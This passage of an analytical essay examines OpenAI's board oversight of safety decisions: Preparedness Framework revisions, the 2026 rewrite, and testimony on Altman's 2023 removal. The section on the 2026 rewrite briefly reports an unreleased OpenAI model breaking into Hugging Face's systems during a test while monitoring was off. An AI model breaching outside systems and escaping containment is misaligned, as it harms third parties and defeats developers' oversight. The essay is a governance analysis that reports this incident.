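- A newly trained model rates "high" for persuasion. The SAG agrees with the rating and recommends safety measures, and Leadership accepts the plan. The board does not overrule the decision.
- A new prompting technique leads the Preparedness team to forecast that a model will become "critical" for cybersecurity within six months. The SAG handles the case urgently, and the chief executive agrees to stop training the model until safeguards are in place. Again the board does not overrule him.

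In both cases the testers, the SAG and the chief executive agree on the cautious option, so the directors have no obvious reason to intervene. These cases are fair illustrations of an ordinary month, but the reversal right matters mainly when the chief executive rejects a warning, and OpenAI gave no example of that.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI replaced the first version on 15 April 2025. The rules on decisions are now in Appendix B, which is a single page long. Setting the two texts side by side gives the following:

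| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leadership is the "default decision-maker" | Leadership makes "all final decisions" and may accept any remaining risk |
| Reversal right | The board may reverse a decision or require another course | Unchanged |
| Who reviews decisions and can require information | The board | The SSC |
| Deciding without the SAG | Leadership may do so | Unchanged |
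| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership; no mention of consultation |
| Monthly report to the board | Yes | No mention |
| Documents sent to the board without a request | Yes | No mention |
| SAG's case shared with the board | Yes | No mention; recommendations go to Leadership |
| Outside audits at the board's request | Yes | No mention; OpenAI uses outside testers when it judges this warranted |

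Version 2 keeps the sentence containing the reversal right almost word for word but changes the sentence before it. In the 2023 version, the board was to have visibility into the process, review decisions and require reports. Version 2 gives these tasks to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), while the full board keeps the power to reverse decisions. On the wording alone, if the committee finds a bad decision, it has to take it to the full board, which has included Altman since March 2024.

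Having a committee do the reviewing makes sense because safety evidence is technical, and a few directors who follow it closely are likely to understand it better than a whole board that looks at it occasionally. OpenAI was also partly writing down what it already did. In February 2025, two months before version 2, it reported in an update on its voluntary commitments that the SSC oversaw major model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

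The cuts to the information the board receives are harder to explain. The monthly report to the board, the promise of unprompted documentation and the consultation on SAG appointments do not appear in Appendix B or anywhere else in version 2. In the document's log of twelve key changes, OpenAI states that it is giving less priority to safety drills, the practice emergencies that the first version required at least once a year. It does not mention removing the board's monthly report.

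OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the change. It was releasing models more often by 2025, and it replaced the monthly cycle with two documents for particular models: a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the measures against misuse. These may well be better than a monthly digest. The SSC may see all of them in practice, but under the written procedure they go to the SAG, whose recommendations go to Leadership.

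The committee still has "visibility into processes" and can require any report it likes. But that is a vaguer promise than OpenAI's earlier one to keep the board "fully informed", and a right to require reports is most useful to someone who already knows there is something to ask about. Under version 2, employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. On paper, then, directors and employees both have to ask for the results, although directors can insist on much more.

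Meanwhile, Leadership's decisions came to depend more on judgement. Version 2 replaced the fixed rule that a released model must rate medium or below with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Version 2 does not require anyone to bring such a decision to the directors before it takes effect, though a board might reasonably want to examine it first.

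Version 2 also no longer names the Preparedness team, which in 2023 wrote the monthly report and could ask for an urgent review. It refers only to "our team" or "we" instead. A later report that OpenAI had disbanded the team is disputed. The company's 2026 governance document lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes, which is evidence that the post existed but doesn't show whether a separate team still did. The more important change for the board came in April 2025, when the written rules stopped requiring any team to report to it.

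### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document covers smaller disasters than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It has no reversal right of its own. Section 6, on who is responsible for managing risk, refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

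Section 6 also mentions the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary that is the legal provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the European Union. Its directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI did not say whether they can reverse a decision made in San Francisco. If they refused to accept a model's risk, the most likely result would be a dispute about releasing it in Europe, but this is a guess, since the document describes the arrangement in one sentence.

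Important changes to the document go to the SSC and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI has to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. As with the reversal right, the company acts and the directors review, since oversight does not require their approval. The document also identifies the SSC as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This clarifies version 2, which predates the October 2025 restructuring and refers only to the "OpenAI Board of Directors".

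The section on safety incidents is less helpful to the directors. After an incident, staff have to assess how serious it is, notify the "appropriate internal teams" and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The section does not mention telling the board, though OpenAI's more detailed internal response plan may.

### The rewrite of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. This was close to the second scenario in the 2023 framework, and OpenAI did pause some of its work on Astra.

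OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework no longer suited the systems it was building and that most of it dated from December 2023. The board's right to reverse safety decisions is one of the parts from that date. However, the changes listed in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern the models, not who has authority over them. OpenAI planned to strengthen monitoring, build in safeguards earlier in development, apply tougher ones when scaling up the later stages of training, and use more computing power to understand how its systems reason.

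OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Directors can reverse a recorded decision much more easily than they can correct a mistaken estimate that nobody inside the company has questioned, especially if their own information is based on that estimate.

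OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level, but it did not do so. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first model to meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The post linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in force.

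This was an expectation and not a promise, but version 2 also has a firmer rule that OpenAI must halt further development of a critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for such a model in the same post, and may have regarded this as meeting the rule. Under Appendix B, Leadership was responsible for deciding, on the SAG's advice, whether these safeguards were sufficient, and the board could have reversed that decision.

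At the end of September, the new rules were still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not say whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework or something separate. If OpenAI sent the documentation to its directors, they would have something specific to read while a reversal could still prevent harm.

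OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 of its Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* page for 7 October to 9 November 2026 lists an updated Model Spec, which is its guide to how models should behave, and several reports on new models, but no new framework. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it may review its determinations about risk with the SAG, and that the SSC oversees those determinations. The SAG's participation is also optional in Appendix B. Until OpenAI replaces version 2, the board's power to reverse those determinations rests on the same sentence that OpenAI published in December 2023.

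## Three views of what the episode showed

People still disagree about what Altman's removal showed. Some think the board had no real power over him in practice. Others think it had real power and used it badly. A third group, which includes most of OpenAI's staff, Altman and the directors who took over, thinks the removal was a mistake and that the people who knew the company were right to undo it. Each view implies something different about whether the board could reverse one of Altman's safety decisions.

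### The board's power was empty

Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good, some of whose members worry a great deal about AI. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," he told WIRED for *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. The directors did fire Altman, so Ord presumably meant that they couldn't make the dismissal last.

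Altman had cited the board's power as a reason not to worry about his own. But if a chief executive can return within a week because investors and staff want him back, the board can only remove one who has little support. A popular and successful chief executive most needs a check, because he can take the company where he likes.

Ord said that if the board was "fundamentally powerless", exposing this was probably a good thing. That makes sense, because people who wrongly believe a safeguard works have less reason to ask for another.

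Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, made a similar point on 19 November, before the crisis was resolved. He thought the board's stated reasons were vague, but Fortune reported that he also thought it was not a good sign if the board was easily overpowered, whatever its reasons. His argument applies even if the directors were wrong about Altman, because investors could use the same power to push aside a board that was right.

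Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors on the losing side, came to much the same conclusion in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for other companies, but now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

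They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. If profit took priority even at a company controlled by a nonprofit, they argued, companies with weaker arrangements should expect no better. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman. They thought that his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance".

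*OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, makes the same case much more angrily. It describes a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" who disliked its choice of personnel. It argues that the board now answers to Altman, and that Altman answers to the investors who put him back. It also concedes that no outsider knew why the directors had fired him.

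People who think the board's power was empty disagree about what should replace it. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to regulate, though they accepted that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies and that large ones might capture the regulators. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank in Brussels, told WIRED that governments "are the only ones who can say no to investors". Chowdhury, in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the drama had shown that companies can't police themselves, and that governments and nonprofits needed help to make sure the technology benefits people. (Rumman Chowdhury used to lead Twitter's ethical AI team.)

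An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board was a reason to build stronger internal checks rather than remove internal governance altogether. It called for the people charged with protecting the public to be better insulated from the profit motive and from the company's ordinary hierarchy. This conclusion is more hopeful than Toner and McCauley's, since it allows that a better-protected board might have won.

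### The power was real and the directors used it badly

People who take this view find "powerless" an odd word for directors who dismissed a chief executive, appointed two more in three days and held out until the following Tuesday night. In their view, the directors lacked the cooperation of people who had no vote but whom the company needed, and had done very little to get it.

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put this most bluntly under oath in May 2026. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he said someone on the board should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". He then talked to board members but could not get clear answers about their reasons, and said it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned".

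Nadella wasn't neutral, since Microsoft was an investor and had offered to hire Altman. But his complaint is about how the directors handled the removal, so someone who thought Altman deserved to go could fully agree with it. Shear, whom the directors chose to run the company, said when he took the job that one of his main aims was to investigate the process behind Altman's departure, "which has seriously damaged our trust" (PYMNTS).

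Altman also distinguished the decision from how it was carried out. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he testified that he had told the directors, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," and that they answered that it was too late to stop. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly argued in 2024 that the directors had meant well and that their choice was wrong but not unreasonable. He thought they would have owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation even if the choice had been right.

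David Shrier of Imperial College Business School, who has sat on the boards of several technology companies, told WIRED that the episode was "a colossal failure of governance". He said OpenAI's size and complexity had "clearly outstripped" the directors' ability to oversee it. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about six weeks, which he called "barely enough time to schedule a board meeting". If he is right, the directors would have needed the staff and routines to supervise a company that large well before November, and better communication alone would not have saved them.

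Ann Skeet, who writes about leadership and ethics, is harder to place. In an essay for Fortune (2023), she thought that the directors had made the right choice and that their defeat showed profit had prevailed over ethics, which puts her close to Ord. But she also took the board's dysfunction seriously, and pointed to tensions that had lasted for much of the year. The directors' critics could also use a duty she described against them, which is that a nonprofit board has to manage the organisation's assets prudently. OpenAI could neither do research nor deploy anything if most of its staff quit or its funding ran short. So directors have to consider what will be left of the charity's work after a chief executive is removed, as well as whether the chief executive deserves to go.

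### The removal was a mistake, and others were right to undo it

The employees who signed the staff letter objected both to the decision and to how the directors carried it out. They wrote that firing Altman and pushing out Brockman had "undermined our mission and our company", according to Fortune (2023). They also said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

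The directors' authority rested on their duty to a charitable purpose, and the employees claimed to understand that purpose better. They had some basis for this, since they were building the technology and worked under Altman every day, while three of the four directors who removed him had other jobs. The fourth, Sutskever, worked at OpenAI and ended up signing the employees' letter. If nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of a company thinks its board has made a terrible mistake, it is reasonable to give their view a lot of weight.

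Employees could sign the letter without agreeing with all of this. They also complained that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations, even though senior leaders had tried to address the board's concerns. Someone who signed for that reason might have accepted the removal if the directors had explained it, which would put their view closer to Nadella's. The letter doesn't show how many people signed for each reason.

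Brockman made his view known mostly by resigning. Altman testified at the trial that he had accepted the dismissal at first but doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason. He was so upset that he almost didn't return, but he did because he thought OpenAI and its purpose were in danger. He likened his return to running into "a burning building" (Daily Journal).

Taylor and Summers, two of the directors who replaced the old board, answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist on 30 May 2024. They rejected the claim that concerns about AI safety had made it necessary to replace Altman, and cited the WilmerHale review, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. They added that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming".

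If this account is right, the five days in November look rather reassuring, because a few directors made a serious error and the people who would have had to live with it made them correct it before it did lasting damage. Ord saw the episode as a failed check on the chief executive, but employees could reasonably conclude that they had successfully checked the board.

### A board that answers to no owner

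A related argument is about who should be allowed to hold such power. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the crisis, points out that the board alone decided whether the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, and calls the board "answerable only to itself". Employees who thought the directors had made a bad mistake could not vote them out, so they had to threaten to leave. Critics also asked what qualified a handful of private citizens to act for all of humanity.

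A week before the removal, this independence had looked like a selling point. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that on 10 November Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the audience at a conference in Paris whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one person. He was comparing OpenAI favourably with Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls.

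*AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* compares OpenAI and Anthropic to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and whose job was to preserve the brand's social mission. The paper calls the eventual result a "meltdown". It objects that the AI companies raise billions from investors and then let "self-appointed" people decide how much profit to give up. It argues that regulators should not count on most companies to install such guardians voluntarily, at least without a "kill switch", presumably a way for others to end the guardians' power.

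Governance Intelligence, writing about what appears to be the same paper, adds that boards without clear accountability can destabilise a company, especially when its mission is broad, politically contentious or hard to measure. OpenAI's mission, that its technology "benefits all of humanity", is arguably all three. The concern also applies to other laboratories. ProMarket notes that a trust can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority, and that DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that an ethics board would oversee its most advanced work.

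Defenders of the arrangement can reply that OpenAI was deliberately set up without an owner. McCauley testified that it was "structured to resist pressure from investors", which is hard for directors to do if investors can dismiss them. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as its expert witness, told the jury that nonprofits never have owners. He said that their directors owe loyalty to a mission, and that it is appropriate for them to dismiss a chief executive if they conclude he is not advancing it (The Mendocino Voice). "Answerable only to itself" is a little too strong, since state attorneys general supervise charities, although they are unlikely to settle a boardroom dispute over a weekend.

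Oddly, Altman ended up close to the critics of ownerless boards when he said at Davos that the body overseeing him needed accountability too.

### What each view implies for reversing a safety decision

Ord, Nadella and the employees were all talking about a dismissal, and Ord and the employees spoke before OpenAI had published the board's right to reverse safety decisions. Applying their views to that right therefore requires inference. Suppose Leadership approves a profitable launch against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the directors reverse the decision in time.

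If the board's power is empty, the reversal won't last. Investors and employees who own shares would lose revenue, so they would press the directors to back down. Directors who expected this might never attempt a reversal. The board might still win on minor decisions, and Toner and McCauley's word "reliably" allows for an occasional win on a major one.

If the directors of 2023 simply used their power badly, the result depends on how the new ones behave. They would have to tell Microsoft and the senior staff what they were doing and give a reason that people could check. The framework helps them because the group's written case against the launch gives them an explanation from inside the company. The cuts of April 2025 matter more on this view than on the others, because directors who receive fewer documents have less material to explain their decisions with.

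If the employees were right in 2023, a reversal depends on whether the people who built and tested the model agree with the directors. Altman would find it very hard to resist a reversal they supported, but one they thought foolish would probably fail, and on this view it should. The board's right to reverse safety decisions would then serve mainly as a last resort when the chief executive had ignored warnings from staff.

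Ord and the employees both expect an unpopular reversal to fail but disagree about whether that would be regrettable, so watching one fail would not show which of them was right. A well-explained reversal of a lucrative launch would be a better test, because Nadella's criticism suggests that it could stand and Ord's suggests that it would not. If it did stand, critics of ownerless boards would have a separate worry that nobody could correct directors who had made a mistake.

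### Where the views part

Four questions separate these views:

1. Were the grounds for removing Altman good? Toner and McCauley stand by the decision, while the employees and the later board reject it. Marcus's argument and most of Nadella's work either way.
2. Why did the removal fail? The candidates are the pressure of money, the directors' failure to explain and prepare, and a sound judgement by staff that the decision was wrong. More than one of them could be true.
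3. Does the failure carry over to reversing decisions? A reversal leaves the chief executive in his job and may concern a single model, so fewer people might threaten to leave over it. But it can cost investors a great deal, and it needs the cooperation of the executive whom the board has just overruled.
4. Has the board changed since? New directors could fix a problem of skill or judgement. If the trouble was OpenAI's dependence on investors and on staff who could leave, replacing the directors would do much less.

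## Whether the directors had good grounds, and what they had been told

When the directors dismissed Altman, they accused him of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Most of the examples made public since then came from Sutskever and Toner, who voted to dismiss him, and Murati, who briefly replaced him. Nearly all the examples are about whether Altman told people the truth. Murati's claim that he misled her about a safety review matters most for the board's right to reverse safety decisions.

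| Allegation | Who made it | Under oath? | Answer from Altman or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to his executives and set them against one another | Sutskever, Murati | Yes | Altman rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest |
| He wrongly told Murati that the legal team had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati | Yes | The same general denial |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner, Zilis | Yes | OpenAI had presented the launch as a low-key research preview |
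| He did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | Toner | No, in a podcast | OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and he had no financial interest in the fund |
| He gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | No, in a podcast | Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events |

Altman gave his general denial at the trial in May 2026, under what Newsday called "a barrage of questions" from Musk's lawyer. The denial does little to settle what happened in particular incidents, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

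### Sutskever's memo

Before the removal, Sutskever sent a 52-page memo about Altman to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever explained how he had put the memo together. A forum user posted part of the deposition as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

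Sutskever said he had already told the three directors what he thought of Altman, and that they had been concerned. Either D'Angelo or all three then asked him to collect screenshots in support. He was "pretty careful" about what he included, and he thought Altman should lose his job. The memo therefore presented one side of the case to readers who had already heard it in outline.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and could not remember when the directors had asked for the screenshots. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* similarly reports that he had been thinking about his concerns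 for about a year. The trial testimony, as Reuters reports it, describes a longer effort to gather evidence than the deposition does. It is unclear how much Sutskever had collected before the directors asked for screenshots.

The 52-page figure comes from the deposition, where the memo was Exhibit 19. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation is associated with a figure of about 70 pages. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure covers more than one document, because Sutskever also sent the board a critical memo he had written about Brockman. This is an inference. Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received the Brockman memo.

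Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Leaving Altman out was a sensible precaution if Sutskever was right about him, but it also meant that the person best placed to correct any mistakes in the memo never saw it.

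### How much of the memo was second-hand

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took Sutskever through the memo section by section and asked whether he had checked each story with the people in it. He hadn't, and when she asked why, he said it "didn't occur to" him and that he had fully believed Murati.

The weakest example concerns Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman ran before he worked full-time at OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, publicly denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman. Sutskever also wrote that Brockman had essentially been fired from the payments company Stripe, again relying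 on Murati's word and without asking Brockman.

Other sections described quarrels among senior staff. In one, Sutskever complained that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei. In another, he complained that Altman would neither accept nor reject the conditions set by Dario Amodei, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the conditions were probably unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. This second complaint seems to be more about indecision than lying.

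Sutskever knew some of it firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked whether he perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected before he could answer. Altman may have been lying, or he may have been managing two rivals by telling each of them what they wanted to hear, though people who work for such a manager may see little difference.

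In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether they had done so, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing anyone named in the memo. Two years later he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But he did not withdraw the allegations, and when asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view on one of them, he said no.

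### Murati's testimony

Murati's own testimony fills part of this gap. Jurors watched her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026, and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her answers to the central questions. She said that Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer and had pitted executives against one another. Asked whether she had perceived him as candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always" after a very long pause.

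These are close to the three charges on the first page of Sutskever's memo, and a person who was there has now made them under oath. But Sutskever got much of his material from Murati, so their agreement is often not independent evidence. Both also run AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) reports that Murati had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. This makes her more believable, since someone with a grudge would have had less reason to say it. She supports the directors' view of what Altman was like to work for, but not their decision to dismiss him.

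Someone who did not rely on Murati at all would provide better corroboration. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei was also among the OpenAI staff who compiled memos about Altman. The New Yorker's writers, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, described the memos collectively as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left OpenAI nearly three years before the removal, so he presumably wrote from his own experience of an earlier period. He also runs a competitor, and the sworn testimony does not establish that the directors relied on his notes when they voted.

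### The safety review that a model was supposed to skip

Harrison Dupré reports that Altman once told Murati that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no." The safety board was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors.

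The press report doesn't name the model or give the date, but the model was very probably GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of OpenAI's main model at the time. In Sutskever's deposition, Eddy's questions about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a section of his memo titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. The press report and the deposition almost certainly describe the same incident, because it would be a strange coincidence if Altman had twice misreported a lawyer's view of a safety review to Murati.

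The exact date of the conversation is unclear. Altman was supposedly talking about a review before the release of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced at its developer conference on 6 November 2023, eleven days before his removal. The conversation therefore probably took place that autumn or a little earlier. If so, it was recent when the directors read about it.

The allegation has three parts, and the evidence for them is not equally good:

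- Altman told Murati that the legal team had cleared the model to skip the review. She heard him say it, so her testimony is direct evidence.
- The legal team had not in fact cleared it. The best witness for this is Kwon. Sutskever never asked him, and had only Murati's word that Kwon disagreed with what Altman had said.
- Altman knew that what he said was false. Murati thought he was not telling the truth, but he might have misunderstood a lawyer's qualified answer, or heard what he wanted to hear.

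GPT-4 Turbo may have gone through the review after all. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether it had, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." If the review did take place, the public was no less protected, though Altman might still have tried to avoid it.

Murati's claim is serious even with these gaps. She was the executive in charge of product and safety work, and a false statement that a review was unnecessary could have stopped her from insisting on one. Without a review, the DSB would have produced no finding for the directors to read.

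Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports Murati's testimony that her issue with Altman was "about Sam creating chaos", with Altman saying one thing to one person and something completely different to another. She did not describe the quarrel as one about safety. On this reading, the DSB conversation was an ordinary example of how he dealt with people that happened to involve a safety review.

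### What Toner says the board was not told

Toner's account is more relevant to the board than Sutskever's because she complained mainly about what directors were told. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she testified that events began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. She said a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, led to the firing, rather than any single act.

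Her best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. She testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors with their oversight.

Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supports Toner's account. According to Khaleej Times, Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit, since she works for him and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such ties to him.

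The directors who were not told about ChatGPT's launch were those who did not work at OpenAI, whose job was to supervise management from outside. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board in November 2022 and presumably knew about it.

Altman may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its release. OpenAI had presented it as a research preview, a chat window on top of technology that developers could largely use already, and almost nobody predicted how popular it would become. A chief executive need not call the board about every demonstration. This explains the one omission fairly well, but not why Toner had come to expect such omissions. If Zilis is right that the directors objected strongly, Altman had reason to know from then on that they wanted to hear about launches.

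Toner made two further complaints on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI answered that he had held the fund in his own name as a temporary arrangement and had no financial interest in it. That may well be true, and if so, he was not enriching himself through the fund. The directors still needed to know that he owned it, because they had to judge for themselves whether he had a conflict of interest.

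She also said that on several occasions Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so they could not tell how well these were working. Of her complaints, this one matters most to the board's right to reverse safety decisions, but it is also the vaguest, because she did not say on the podcast which processes or statements she meant. Altman replied within days, just as vaguely, that he significantly disagreed with her recollection of events.

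One possible ground for the dismissal is a test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft reportedly tried the model on users there before the DSB had reviewed it, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the red flags that led to the dismissal. If management didn't mention the test when it told the directors about the DSB's work, the directors would have had a false picture of a process that OpenAI presented as a safeguard. It is harder to establish whether Altman knew of the test when he briefed them, and what he told them.

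### The dispute over Toner's seat

Toner had a quarrel of her own with Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that OpenAI's lawyer described as critical of the company. Sutskever remembered little about the criticism, but he remembered that the article had praised Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI to publish it. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point had supported her removal.

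On the podcast, Toner said that Altman had responded to the article by lying to other directors to push her off the board. If he did, it was about as good a ground for dismissal as any on the list, because he would have lied to the board to change who sat on it, and the directors could have checked this by comparing what he had told each of them.

OpenAI's supporters can point out instead that Altman had been trying to remove Toner from the board before she voted to remove him, which gave her a personal reason to act quickly against him. That motive doesn't explain D'Angelo's or McCauley's vote, and it is an especially poor explanation for Sutskever's, since he had been willing to see Toner go a few weeks earlier.

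The other directors' views are less well documented. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that jurors watched recorded testimony from a former director who had voted for the removal over concerns that Altman's deceptions had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". That phrase is a conclusion and doesn't describe a specific incident. D'Angelo probably asked for the screenshots, voted for the removal and then stayed on the board that took Altman back, so a full account from him would be unusually useful.

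### The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired in December 2023, had much better access to the evidence than the jury or the press. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and others. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the firm had interviewed him. When asked about the integrity of the review, he said he had been too far removed from it to judge.

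OpenAI's published findings criticise the old board for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without warning important people outside the board, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to its concerns. According to the findings, the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he and the other directors had not discussed interviewing the people in his memo, which supports the criticism about the inquiry. He also called the process rushed and put this down to the board's inexperience.

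WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding falls well short of clearing him, though people have often read it that way. Conduct mandates removal only if a board has no acceptable alternative, and very little short of a serious crime would meet that standard. A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to.

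WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November had "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. So the accusation about candour was the directors' real reason, though that does not mean the accusation was true. OpenAI's summary attributes the removal to a "breakdown in trust", which could mean either that Altman had misled the directors or that they had been too quick to suspect him.

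Readers cannot settle this from the evidence, because OpenAI released only a summary of about a page. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Reinstates Sam Altman To Board Of Directors* noted at the time that the full report had not come out. Critics have complained that there was no written report at all. OpenAI's wording is compatible with this, since it wrote that WilmerHale had "briefed" the committee several times on its conclusions and did not mention a written report. If the critics are right, even later directors could read only notes of those briefings.

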